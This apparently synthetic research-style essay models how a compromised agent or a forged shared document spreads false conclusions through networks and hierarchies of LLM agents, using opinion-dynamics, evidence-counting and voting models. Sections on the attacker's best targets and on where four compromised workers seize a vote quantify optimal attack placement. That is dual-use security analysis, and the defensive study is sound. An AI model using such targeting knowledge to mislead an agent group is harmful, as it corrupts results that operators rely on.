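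Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested that possibility. They gave 30 agents assigned stances on climate change, vaccines or gun control, let them exchange posts on random networks, and measured their opinions from the text of the posts. They then fitted several models and tested them on separate runs, which is harder than predicting the last rounds of the same run. The Friedkin-Johnsen model did no better than DeGroot's, and the weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one opinion shared by all the agents, a default that depended on the language model and the topic, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

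The experiments by Abedini and colleagues do not easily distinguish these two explanations. Their honest agents were copies of one language model answering the same question, so an agent's own first judgement and the model's default answer were usually the same. After the first round, each prompt contained the agent's latest answer, its latest probabilities and a short memory note, but not its original answer. The agents may well have moved back towards their first answers because the model reread the question and reached its usual conclusion.

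The position formulas still hold after this change. If d is the shared default, an honest agent settles at (1 − ψ)d + ψ × its neighbours' average, which has the same form as before. The attacker's share depends on ψ and w, not on what the anchor is, so a compromised hub still does the most damage and a compromised leaf the least. But a shared default should reassure a defender less than separate first judgements, whose separate errors partly cancel out. The default can be wrong for every agent at once, and adding more copies of the same model won't correct it.

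### No standard value for peer pull

Published fits imply very different values of ψ. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss an invented question, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The two classical models matched DeepSeek V3 agents closely and Mistral Large agents poorly. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, between 82% and 98% of each new opinion came on average from the previous round's opinions, depending on the language model, and the rest came from the first opinion. After accounting for the weight agents gave themselves, those averages imply a ψ between roughly 0.77 and 0.97. Probine and colleagues' fitted weights imply a ψ between about 0.01 and 0.49, if the shared default and the starting opinion together count as the anchor.

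The topics probably explain much of the gap. A language model has no settled view of a fictional Noah, but its training may well have given it one about vaccines. The prompts matter too. He and colleagues included each agent's first opinion in its later prompts when they tested the Friedkin-Johnsen version, but not when they tested DeGroot's. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), a study of repeated judgements by groups of agents, suggests that agents respond only to their current prompt and do not build up an opinion over rounds. If so, a developer partly decides how strongly each agent holds to its own judgement by choosing whether each prompt repeats the original question, the source material or the agent's first answer.

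*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the position experiment, fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to fully connected groups of five agents. The rule fitted well again, but its parameters, including ψ, varied a lot from question to question even within one group. The agents also tended to reach agreement, which the paper describes as unexpected under the model unless anchoring is weak or absent. Agents that were more confident than the others in their group usually had the most influence, whether or not they were right.

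The same hierarchy might easily contain a compromised leaf on one question and give in to it on the next, as the petFood group did. A defender who measures ψ on easy questions will probably underestimate the damage a compromised leaf can do on hard ones.

### Networks other than stars

In a star network, an agent is either at the centre or at the edge, and in a fully connected group every position is the same. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied larger networks in which the number of links varies widely from agent to agent. Its 10,000 simulated agents played a game in which two agents each pick one of two words and try to match. To avoid querying a language model at every step, the simulation used tables of how four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, choose a word after each possible sequence of recent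 games.

Passaro and colleagues started with a population that agreed on one of two words, then had some agents insist on the other. They looked for the smallest fraction of these agents that would overturn the established word in at least half of the runs. On the network with the most uneven links, the median fraction was 3% when these agents occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest links. On a network with more even links, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%. Placing the agents in the best-connected positions never required more of them than random placement, which never required more than placing them in the least connected positions.

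This extends the advantage of central positions well beyond star networks, but the game differs from most work in a hierarchy because neither word is correct, so the agents have no right answer to return to. Well-connected agents also play more often, which may explain part of their power. In this population, 3% is 300 agents, slightly more than the number with 36 or more links. An attacker may therefore need to compromise most of the hubs in a network that has many, rather than the single hub of a star.

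## What truthful signals change

An anchored agent returns to its own first judgement, which may be wrong. Many agents in a hierarchy can do better by opening a source document, running a test or looking something up. A truthful signal is evidence about the right answer that reaches an agent from outside the group. How well it protects the group depends on how agents combine it with what they hear from one another. If agents give the evidence the same weight in every update, the damage from a compromised agent shrinks with distance from that agent. If agents add up evidence and share their totals, a compromised agent that keeps claiming more evidence can win over the whole group, even when each honest agent could have found the answer alone.

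### Evidence with a constant weight

The truth weight λ is the share of an agent's updated opinion that comes from truthful signals. The influence weights divide up the rest, including the part that comes from the agent's own previous opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ × 0 + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The 0 stands for the right answer and is written out to show where the evidence enters. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, introduced a rule of this kind, in which agents average only opinions close to their own. They prove that if every member gives the truth some weight, however small, the group agrees on it under fairly weak conditions. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) adds a proof that members who attend to the evidence reach the truth even when others ignore it. According to *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017), the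 others may never reach it. Members who ignore the evidence still respond to their peers, but a fixed-opinion agent doesn't, so it causes an error that never goes away.

The backward random walk gives the size of that error. As with an anchor, the walk can stop at each honest agent, but now it stops at the truth, with probability λ. An agent's settled error is the probability that its walk reaches the compromised agent before it stops at the truth. The truth acts like the opposing fixed-opinion agent in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, except that every honest agent reads it directly, so the compromised agent can't cut anyone off from it.

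A walk stops with probability λ, the truth weight, before each step. If it needs at least *d* steps to reach the compromised agent, the error is therefore at most (1 − λ)ᵈ. The error equals this bound in a line where each agent reads only the one below it. With λ at 0.2, the first four agents above the compromised one have errors of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. With λ at 0.05, the fourth agent's error is 0.81. In the three-agent chain where plain averaging gave both honest agents an error of 1, setting λ to 0.2 reduces the manager's error to 0.55 and the orchestrator's to 0.36.

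This rule has the same form as anchoring, with λ in place of γ and the truth in place of the first judgement, so the formulas for hubs, leaves and fully connected groups still apply. However, honest mistakes now eventually disappear, because the starting opinions lose a share λ of their remaining weight each round. With λ at 0.05, they still have 60% of their original weight after ten rounds.

### Evidence that adds up

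A constant weight doesn't reflect that a hundred tests are better evidence than one. In *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, Vial and Subramanian (2022) study agents that keep count of their evidence. Their model was written for social networks and fake news, but it also fits a software example. Suppose a group wants to know how often a program passes a randomised test, and the true rate θ is 0.8. The compromised agent insists that the rate is 0. Here a lower estimate means more damage, the reverse of the opinion scale used so far.

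Each honest agent keeps a count of passes, α, and a count of failures, β, and its estimate is α / (α + β). In every round it runs one test, adds the result to its own counts, and then mixes them with the average counts of the agents it reads:

αᵢ(t) = (1 − η)[αᵢ(t−1) + sᵢ(t)] + η × (average of αⱼ(t−1) over the agents *i* reads)

Here sᵢ(t) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and η is the weight on other agents. The failure count follows the same rule, with 1 − sᵢ(t) in place of sᵢ(t). The fixed-opinion agent always reports zero passes and raises its failure count by 1 − η every round, so it claims more and more evidence for the same opinion. Its failure count rises as fast as an honest agent's total can.

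The smallest example has one honest agent that reads only the fixed-opinion agent. With η at 0.5, all counts starting at zero and test results at their average, it goes like this:

| Round | Pass count | Total count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 50.0 | 0.02 |

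The agent starts with the right answer and then loses it, even though it runs a sound test every round. Each mixing step replaces half of its counts with counts that contain no passes, so a test's contribution halves every round. The contributions of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, ... never add up to more than 0.8, while the total keeps growing because the fixed-opinion agent keeps adding claimed failures. A constant truth weight of 0.5 would have kept the estimate at 0.4 forever.

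In a larger group, honest agents also pass real test results to one another, which slows the loss. The share of *k*-round-old evidence that is still honest equals the chance that a backward walk of *k* rounds has not yet met a fixed-opinion agent. Evidence is therefore mostly real when it is recent and mostly false when it is old. As the discussion gets longer, the old evidence eventually outweighs the recent evidence, and the agents "forget", in Vial and Subramanian's word. They prove that if every honest agent reads a fixed-opinion agent, directly or through others, all the estimates go to 0 with probability 1. As in plain averaging, distance from the fixed-opinion agents delays the takeover but does not limit it.

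### How long the truth lasts

Vial and Subramanian also work out how long the agents hold on to the truth in large random networks. T is the number of rounds. The quantity 1 − p is the chance that a step back from a typical honest agent leads to a fixed-opinion agent, where agents with more readers count for more. As the network grows, the estimate of a randomly chosen honest agent approaches one of three values:

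- θ, if T(1 − p) shrinks to 0
- θ(1 − e^(−cη)) / (cη), if T(1 − p) approaches a positive number c
- 0, if T(1 − p) grows without limit

A walk moves to another agent with probability η each round, and a share 1 − p of those moves end at a fixed-opinion agent. Evidence that is *k* rounds old is therefore still honest with probability about e^(−ηk(1−p)). Averaging this over T rounds gives the middle formula.

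With θ at 0.8, η at 0.9 and c at 1, the estimate is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.9)) / 0.9, or about 0.53. It is 0.77 when c is 0.1 and 0.09 when c is 10. An attacker gets diminishing returns from raising c. Going from 0 to 1 lowers the estimate by 0.27, but going from 1 to 2 lowers it by only 0.16 more.

Vial and Subramanian describe the forgetting as sudden. In their example, agents know the truth after (1 − p)^(−0.99) rounds and have lost it by (1 − p)^(−1.01). This is correct in the limit as the share of fixed-opinion agents approaches zero, but a sudden drop would be hard to see in a group of ordinary size. If 1 − p is 0.01, the middle formula gives estimates of 0.54 at round 95 and 0.52 at round 105. The theorem also covers only discussions whose length grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. For a working group of agents, the formula is best treated as a rough guide to a gradual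 decline.

### Capping stated confidence

The takeover depends on the fixed-opinion agent claiming more evidence every round. Vial and Subramanian do not cover the case where its failure count stops growing at a cap B, but the outcome follows from their update rule.

Once an honest agent's average counts stop changing, the rule rearranges to:

αᵢ = θ(1 − η)/η + (average of αⱼ over the agents *i* reads)

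Each step of the backward walk therefore adds θ(1 − η)/η passes, until the walk reaches the fixed-opinion agent, which has none. Let τ be (1 − η)/η times the expected number of backward steps from agent *i* to the fixed-opinion agent. Agent *i* then settles at θτ passes and (1 − θ)τ + B failures, so

settled estimate = θτ / (τ + B)

Random test results make the actual estimate fluctuate around this value. The estimate is half the true rate when τ equals B, and an agent much further away than that barely detects the attack.

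The ten-agent star shows the effect. With η at 0.5, τ is simply the expected number of steps: 1 from a leaf to a compromised hub, 17 from the hub to a compromised leaf, and 18 from another leaf. (The earlier figures of 2 and 36 for this star also counted rounds in which the walk stayed where it was.) With the true rate at 0.8, the estimates are:

| Cap B | Leaves, hub compromised | Hub, leaf compromised | Other leaves, leaf compromised |
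|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A low cap makes position matter again: a compromised leaf does little harm, while a compromised hub still does a lot.

A defender doesn't know which agent is compromised, so in practice any cap has to apply to every agent. If each agent scales down the counts it passes on so that they never total more than B, every message eventually carries the same weight. The rule then becomes the constant-weight rule with truth weight λ = κ / (κ + B), where κ = (1 − η)/η. For the star with a cap of 5, λ is 1/6. When the hub is compromised, the leaves' estimates are 0.13. When a leaf is compromised, the estimates are 0.61 for the hub and 0.64 for the other leaves. These results are almost the same as when only the attacker is capped. However, honest agents also pool less of their evidence,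 so a tighter cap makes their estimates noisier.

Language-model agents seldom exchange counts, but they do exchange claims such as "I have checked this again and it still fails". If a manager becomes surer each time it reads that sentence, there is no cap on how much repetition can sway it, but treating all the repetitions as a single report sets a strict cap.

### The attacker's best targets

Vial and Subramanian then consider which honest agents an attacker should target. The attacker can add a fixed number of links from fixed-opinion agents to honest ones. It doesn't have a map of the network, but it knows how many agents each honest agent reads and how many agents read that agent. The theorem suggests making p as small as possible by targeting agents that have many readers and read few others.

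Suppose one agent has 20 readers and reads 2 others. Adding one false link makes a third of its input false, and multiplying that share by its 20 readers gives a score of 20/3, or 6.7. An agent with 20 readers that reads 20 others scores 20/21, or just under 1, and an agent with 2 readers that reads 2 others scores 2/3. A second false link to the first agent raises the false share of its input from a third to a half. This adds 3.3 to its score, so the second link is still a better use of the budget than a first link to either of the others.

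If the attacker could place fractions of links, the best plan would be:

false links to agent *i* = (number of agents *i* reads) × (√rᵢ / h − 1), or none if this is negative

Here rᵢ is the number of agents that read *i* divided by the number *i* reads, and h is a constant that depends on the budget. Agents with a low ratio get no false links. Two targeted agents with the same ratio have the same proportion of false input. Finding the best whole number of links for each agent takes too long in networks with millions of agents, so Vial and Subramanian also place links at random in proportion to this formula. They prove that in large networks, under mild conditions, this method is very likely to achieve at least about half of the best possible reduction in p.

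They tested both methods in simulations on four real networks: Gnutella, a peer-to-peer network with 6,301 members; Wiki-Vote, from elections of Wikipedia administrators, with 7,115; Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million; and LiveJournal, a blogging platform with 4.8 million. They added one false link for every 400 existing links and ran 101 rounds, with η at 0.9. For most of that time, their methods pushed the average estimate lower than any alternative, including choosing targets at random, by number of readers, or by the plain ratio of an agent's readers to the agents it reads. The exact method, practical only on the two smaller networks, did noticeably better than the random one.

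Their methods also beat PageRank, a standard measure of influence designed to rank web pages. Vial and Subramanian found this surprising, because PageRank uses the whole pattern of links and their methods use only the number of links each agent has. A likely reason is that PageRank measures how far an agent's opinion spreads but not how easily one more source can change that opinion. The simulations show which targets are best when every agent follows the count-sharing rule, but they didn't test whether people or language models follow it.

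### Targets and time in a hierarchy

In an agent hierarchy, the agents with few sources and many readers include a planner that reads a single brief and writes the plan every worker follows, and an agent that keeps the group's shared notes and gets its facts from one search agent. An orchestrator that reads twenty reports has as many readers, but one false report should influence it less because it is a small part of what the orchestrator reads. This assumes that agents give their sources equal attention, and a report that sounds urgent may get more.

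These attacks give an honest agent an extra bad source without taking over any existing agent, so they show where a poisoned document, a rogue tool or a newly added agent would do the most harm. If an attacker takes over the planner itself, its few sources no longer matter, and it is dangerous because many agents read its output.

The risk also depends on the number of rounds. A subagent that reports once and stops finishes long before any forgetting could set in. The risk is greater in groups that work for days, keep notes and reread one another's summaries. An agent that reruns the test before each answer is close to the constant-weight model, while one that carries forward a summary of everything it has heard is closer to the counting model. Such a summary rarely records which claims were new and which were repeats. In *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and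 Jadbabaie (2017) describe a related habit called "imperfect recall", in which agents treat a neighbour's current belief as if it summed up everything that neighbour has observed.

### Groups without a fixed-opinion agent

The same simple sharing works very well when everyone listens. *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) studies agents that assign a probability to each possible answer. In each round, an agent uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities on a new private signal, then averages the result with its neighbours' probabilities. The procedure is called non-Bayesian because the averaging ignores where the neighbours' beliefs came from.

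Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that every agent ends up certain of the truth under four conditions. Every agent must be able to influence every other, at least indirectly. Each must give some weight to its own evidence, and at least one must start by thinking the truth possible. For each wrong answer, at least one agent must receive evidence that distinguishes that answer from the truth.

The group learns the truth however influence is distributed, even if the most persuasive agents are the worst informed. In one example, seven agents form a ring, and each has evidence that can rule out only one of seven wrong answers. Together they all learn the truth, which none of them could find alone. *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2011) shows that the group learns exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the network and the signals. According to Jadbabaie and Molavi, in *Foundations of Non-Bayesian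 Social Learning*, if agents differ only in the quality of their evidence, the group learns fastest when the best informed are the most central. If each agent has some crucial piece of information, the group learns fastest when those with the best signals are the least central.

A single member that nobody can influence breaks the first condition. Jadbabaie and colleagues give an example with two agents. The first gets conclusive evidence every round but gives weight α to the belief of the second, which has no useful evidence and listens to nobody. If the second is certain of the wrong answer, the first's error stays at α forever. The first would have known the truth after one observation if it had ignored the second.

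Weaker evidence can lead to complete failure even under this rule. Suppose there are two possible answers and an honest agent gives half its weight to a colleague that is certain of the wrong one. Averaging then cuts the odds the agent assigns to the right answer at least in half each round, so its own evidence has to more than double those odds on average to stop its belief in the truth from falling to zero. A test that is right 80% of the time is strong enough, since it multiplies the odds by about 2.3 in a typical round, but a test that is right 70% of the time multiplies them by only 1.4. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning and the Spread of Misinformation in Networks* likewise finds that agents with fixed opinions cause lasting distortion despite a constant supply of new information, and that the amount of distortion depends on their position.

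Evidence also has to arrive regularly. In *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network*, Wang and Chazelle study agents that have no fixed opinions and become more certain with every message they receive. The group reaches the truth if each agent receives a truthful signal at least once in every fixed number of rounds. But in one case they construct, two agents receive truthful signals infinitely often and still never reach the truth, because they listen only to each other for longer and longer stretches. The learning speed they can guarantee also falls when agents read more peers. A long-running group of AI agents that tests its work often at the start and seldom later might have a similar problem.

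### Shared models and shared sources

Jadbabaie and colleagues' last condition is that the group's combined evidence must distinguish the truth from every alternative. Molavi and Jadbabaie show in *Aggregate Observational Distinguishability is Necessary and Sufficient for Social Learning* that this condition is necessary. It may be the hardest for a group of AI agents to meet. Copies of one language model that share a wrong default answer may not meet it, particularly if they all read the same document. Jadbabaie and colleagues note that agents with identical kinds of evidence eventually learn no more from their neighbours than they would alone.

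Vial and Subramanian's model assumes that every agent gets a fresh, independent observation in every round, so its counts are wrong here even without an attacker. Ten agents that read the same test log have one observation, but their counts rise as if they had ten. If the errors in any two agents' checks have a correlation of ρ, *m* checks are equivalent to m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten checks are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of checks is equivalent to more than 2.

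Agents can also lose evidence by sharing only their conclusions. In another example from Jadbabaie and colleagues, two agents each see heads or tails every round and must work out whether their results always match or always differ. Each agent sees heads half the time either way, so neither has a conclusion to share and neither ever learns the answer. Comparing their raw results from a single round would settle it. A manager could likewise miss the answer if two workers each report only "inconclusive".

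The outside evidence may be false. *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius) studies a manipulator who feeds false news to chosen agents, while a few others know the truth and never change their minds. An honest agent's belief in the wrong answer settles at a weighted average of its own evidence, counted as 1 if false and 0 if true, and the beliefs of the agents it reads. Suppose agents A, B and C stand in a line, an agent that knows the truth stands next to C, and each honest agent gives equal weight to its own evidence and to each neighbour. If false news reaches only A, the three beliefs settle at 0.62, 0.23 and 0.08. If it reaches A and C, they settle at 0.69, 0.38 and 0.46, and B is misled even though no false news reached it directly.

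In this setting, giving more weight to outside evidence can make a group easier to manipulate. Mostagir and colleagues find that groups are most vulnerable when agents give moderate weight to the outside evidence they each receive. If agents give it very little weight, the whole group follows the members who know the truth. If they give it moderate weight, the manipulator can reach a few agents and let them mislead the rest. If they give it nearly all the weight, the manipulator has to spend resources on reaching each agent separately. A group of AI agents that all read from one shared folder may not have that last protection, because a single forged file reaches them all.

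## Top, middle or bottom: a three-level hierarchy worked through

The example here is a tree of 13 agents, with an orchestrator at the top, three managers below it, and three workers below each manager. It includes a middle level, which a star network lacks, because a manager's position is the hardest to judge by intuition. The tree fits the definition in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), where a hierarchy is a directed tree in which parent agents call their children as tools and each child treats its parent as its user.

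In each case, one of the 13 agents is compromised and its opinion stays at 1, the wrong answer. The other 12 are honest. The correct answer is 0, so an honest agent's opinion equals its error. All the damage figures for this tree are calculated from the equations shown, not measured on a running system.

### Talk in both directions

Suppose each honest agent gives a constant truth weight λ to outside evidence and divides the rest equally among its neighbours. The orchestrator has three neighbours, a manager has four and a worker has one. Let a = 1 − λ. If the orchestrator is compromised, the managers settle at m and the workers at w, where

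m = a(1 + 3w) / 4 and w = a × m, so m = a / (4 − 3a²)

With λ at 0.2, m is 0.38 and w is 0.31. The average over the 12 honest agents is (3m + 9w) / 12, or 0.33.

There is a quicker way to get the other cases. Only one path joins any two agents in a tree, so a compromised agent's effect on a distant agent is a product of factors, one for each link on the path. The factor for a link into an agent with *n* neighbours is

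f = a / (n − a × S)

where S is the sum of the factors on that agent's links out to its other neighbours. S is there because an agent that has moved its neighbours then hears its own opinion back from them. Rossi and Frasca (2016), in *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation*, study the same contest between one fixed opinion and a constant outside signal. Building on the work of Vassio and colleagues, they prove that agents in a tree can calculate everyone's influence exactly by passing messages to their neighbours. The number of steps equals the number of links on the tree's longest path, which is four here.

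The 13-agent tree has only four different factors:

| Link | Factor | Value at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to its worker | a | 0.80 |
| Orchestrator to manager | a / (4 − 3a²) | 0.385 |
| Manager to orchestrator | u = a / [3 − 2a² / (4 − 3a²)] | 0.335 |
| Worker to its manager | a / (4 − 2a² − a × u) | 0.326 |

For example, a compromised worker moves a worker in another branch by 0.326 × 0.335 × 0.385 × 0.80, or about 0.03. The full results at λ = 0.2 are:

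| Compromised agent | Orchestrator's opinion | Honest managers | Honest workers | Average of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Manager | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.80 below it, 0.10 elsewhere | 0.30 |
| Worker | 0.11 | 0.33 above it, 0.04 elsewhere | 0.26 beside it, 0.03 elsewhere | 0.10 |

A compromised orchestrator moderately misleads all the other agents. A compromised manager has a similar average effect, but two thirds of it falls on its own three workers, which read only that manager's output.

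The number of agents reached therefore depends heavily on the threshold. If an agent counts as reached when its opinion passes 0.5, the compromised manager reaches three agents and the compromised orchestrator reaches none. If the threshold is 0.3, the orchestrator reaches all 12, the manager reaches four and the worker reaches one.

### Why the top two change places

The truth weight also affects the order:

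| λ | Average error: orchestrator compromised | Manager compromised | Worker compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The compromised orchestrator and the compromised manager do equal damage when λ is just under 0.25. Above that, the manager does more.

When agents rely heavily on evidence, an error fades quickly with each link, so nearly all the damage is to agents that read the compromised one directly. The orchestrator has three direct readers, and each gives it a quarter of the attention left over after the evidence, for a combined direct shift of 3 × a/4, or 0.75a. A manager has four direct readers. Its three workers each give it all their remaining attention and the orchestrator gives it a third, for a combined direct shift of 3a + a/3, or about 3.3a.

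When agents rely little on evidence, errors persist across more links, so the orchestrator's central position matters more. Every other agent is within two links of the orchestrator. If a manager is compromised instead, six of the nine workers are three links away, and the error can reach them only through an honest orchestrator and another honest manager.

The orchestrator's own result shows no such reversal. A compromised orchestrator's opinion is 1 whatever λ is. For the three values of λ in the table, a compromised manager moves an honest orchestrator's opinion to 0.59, 0.34 and 0.18, and a compromised worker moves it to 0.34, 0.11 and 0.03.

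The crossing point also depends on how much weight managers give the orchestrator. Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *Dynamics of Influence on Hierarchical Structures*, studied trees with no truthful signals and a top agent that never changes its opinion. In very deep trees, the top agent's influence weakens with depth if agents give more weight to all those below them combined than to the one above. Equal attention gives those below more combined weight here, since a manager listens to three workers and one orchestrator. If managers instead give half their attention to the orchestrator and share the other half among their workers, the crossing point rises from about 0.25 to about 0.58. At λ = 0.5, a compromised orchestrator then does slightly more damage than a compromised manager, with an average error of 0.18 against 0.16. Language-model agents that treat their parent's messages as a user's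 instructions may well be closer to this version.

Fotouhi and Rabbat also studied the case where the whole bottom level holds one fixed opinion and the top holds an opposing one. As long as each agent above the bottom had more than one agent below it, the average opinion was always closer to the bottom level's, whatever the weights. In the 13-agent tree with equal attention and no other evidence, if the orchestrator is compromised but all nine workers hold firmly to the right answer, the managers' opinions stay at 0.25.

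The workers at the bottom level have just as much influence together when they are wrong. If one forged document fixes all nine at 1, the orchestrator settles at 0.57 with λ at 0.2, well above the 0.34 that a single compromised manager produces. Compromising a single worker gives an attacker little influence, but workers often share sources, so one forged document can mislead many of them.

### Reports that only travel up

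Many hierarchies work in a single pass: each worker checks the evidence and reports, each manager combines three reports, and the orchestrator combines three more. Nobody below hears the result. An honest worker then has an error of 0, while managers and the orchestrator still give λ to evidence of their own. The orchestrator's error is

- (1 − λ) / 3 if a manager is compromised
- (1 − λ)² / 9 if a worker is compromised

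A compromised manager is one of three reporting to the orchestrator, whose own evidence weakens the manager's report once. A compromised worker is one of nine, and its report is weakened twice, first by its manager's evidence and then by the orchestrator's. When λ is 0.2, the orchestrator's error is 0.27 with a compromised manager and 0.07 with a compromised worker. When λ is 0.5, the errors are 0.17 and 0.03. The errors are slightly lower than with two-way communication because the agents below no longer repeat the orchestrator's own error back to it.

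Averaging also makes errors additive. At λ = 0.2, four compromised workers move the orchestrator by 0.28, whichever managers they report to. This is slightly more than one compromised manager moves it.

A security team that ranked positions by the average over the honest agents would get the opposite order, with the worker first and the orchestrator last, though these averages are tiny. A compromised orchestrator misleads no other agents, since none of them reads its output. A compromised manager misleads only the orchestrator, for an average of 0.022 at λ = 0.2. A compromised worker misleads its manager by 0.27 and the orchestrator by 0.07, for an average of 0.028.

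Multiplying a factor for each link assumes that language models pass errors on roughly linearly. Yu, Lu and colleagues tested a more elaborate version of that assumption in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), using three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow, one of them hierarchical. They ran each question with and without a planted error and had another language model score how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passed on several types of error, then chained the estimates to predict how much the final output would change in new runs.

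The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 across the three models, compared with 0.47 for a direct fit from the planted error to the final output. The predicted sizes were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct fit's 0.25 to 0.26. If the 13-agent tree behaves similarly, the order of the calculated figures is more reliable than their exact values.

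The experiment is also relevant to the forged document. Yu and colleagues found that giving the same factual error to every agent that received the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while giving it to a single agent lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points.

### Instructions that only travel down

Now suppose each agent reads only its own evidence and the agent above it. A compromised orchestrator moves each manager to 1 − λ and each worker to (1 − λ)². A compromised manager moves its three workers to 1 − λ, and a compromised worker moves no other agent.

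| Compromised agent | Honest agents affected | Average error at λ = 0.2 | Average error at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 12 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Manager | 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Worker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The orchestrator's lead is largest here because no honest workers report back to steady the managers' opinions. But if we count an agent as reached only when its opinion passes 0.5, the orchestrator and a manager tie when λ is between about 0.29 and 0.5. In that range, the orchestrator reaches the three managers but not the workers, and a manager reaches its three workers.

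These figures probably understate the damage when the instructions themselves are wrong. A worker seldom sees the whole task, so its truth weight may be close to zero on whether its manager sent it to the right function. If that weight is zero, the compromised orchestrator completely misleads all 12 agents, and a compromised manager completely misleads three.

If instructions go down once and reports come back once, a compromised manager gains nothing by misleading its workers, because it can send up a false report whatever they found. The orchestrator's error is (1 − λ)/3 either way. Misleading the workers matters when they change files themselves or carry the error into another task. If the workers' own changes are the product, the average error in their work at λ = 0.2 is 0.64 with a compromised orchestrator, 0.27 with one compromised manager and 0.11 with one compromised worker, where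 all of the error is in that worker's own work.

### A majority vote at each level

An orchestrator that must choose between two answers can't report an average, so it may take a vote. Suppose each honest worker is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each manager passes on the answer that at least two of its three workers gave, and the orchestrator does the same with its managers. If each voter is wrong with probability *e*, a majority of three is wrong with probability

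3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

A worker's error rate of 10% becomes 2.8% for a manager and 0.23% for the orchestrator.

A compromised worker always votes for the wrong answer, so its manager is wrong unless both of the other workers are right: 1 − 0.9² = 19%. For the orchestrator to be wrong, either both of the other managers must be wrong, or exactly one of them must be wrong together with this one:

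0.028² + 0.19 × 2 × 0.028 × 0.972 = 1.1%

If a manager is compromised, the orchestrator is wrong unless both honest managers are right, which gives 1 − 0.972² = 5.5%.

| Compromised agent | Final error rate, workers 90% accurate | Workers 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 12% |
| Worker | 1.1% | 22% |
| Manager | 5.5% | 39% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% |

Voting protects the result from a single compromised manager or worker because one wrong vote changes nothing unless others are wrong too. That protection depends on accurate workers. When workers are 70% accurate, most of the extra wrong votes that the compromised agent needs come from honest mistakes.

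The physicist Serge Galam has studied layered voting of this kind since the 1980s as a model of political parties and firms. In *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (Galam, 2005), small random groups elect representatives by majority, who form new groups and elect others, and so on up to a president. Each level shrinks the minority. With groups of three, a view that 45% hold at the bottom practically vanishes after eight levels. When most workers are wrong, the same process makes errors more common at each level. If each worker in the 13-agent tree is right only 40% of the time, the managers are wrong 65% of the time and the orchestrator 72%.

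Galam's calculation assumes that voters at the bottom form their opinions independently, as *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited* (2013) makes explicit. The errors of nine copies of one language model may not be independent. If all nine make the same mistakes, the orchestrator is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single worker.

The rule for ties can do more harm than a compromised worker. In *Sociophysics*, Galam (2008) describes voting in groups of four where the side already in power wins a tie. Its opponents then need about 77% support at the bottom to take the top. In a simulation with 16,384 voters, a side with 76% support at the bottom still lost the presidency, and it won with 77%. Suppose 16 workers in groups of four look for a fault that exists, each finds it 70% of the time, and a tie counts as "no fault". After two levels of voting, the chance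 that the top agent reports the fault is only 57%. After five levels, it would be about 3%.

### Four workers out of nine

In a flat vote among nine workers, it takes five compromised workers to control the outcome however the others vote, but in the tree four are enough. Galam (2017) works through this same arrangement of three groups of three in *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying*. Two compromised workers under one manager decide that manager's vote, two under another decide a second, and two of the three managers decide the result. Three compromised workers are too few because they can control only one manager's vote.

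Four compromised workers gain control only if they are in the right places, which is true for 27 of the 126 ways to choose four workers from nine. Five compromised workers fail to gain control in 27 of the 126 possible choices, when three are under one manager and the other two are under different managers. In a flat vote, placement doesn't matter.

Placement matters before the attacker has full control, too. With 90% accurate honest workers, three compromised workers produce these final error rates:

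| Where the three compromised workers are | Final error rate |
|---|---|
| All under one manager | 5.5% |
| One under each manager | 9.5% |
| Two under one manager, one under another | 21% |
| In a flat vote of nine | 11% |

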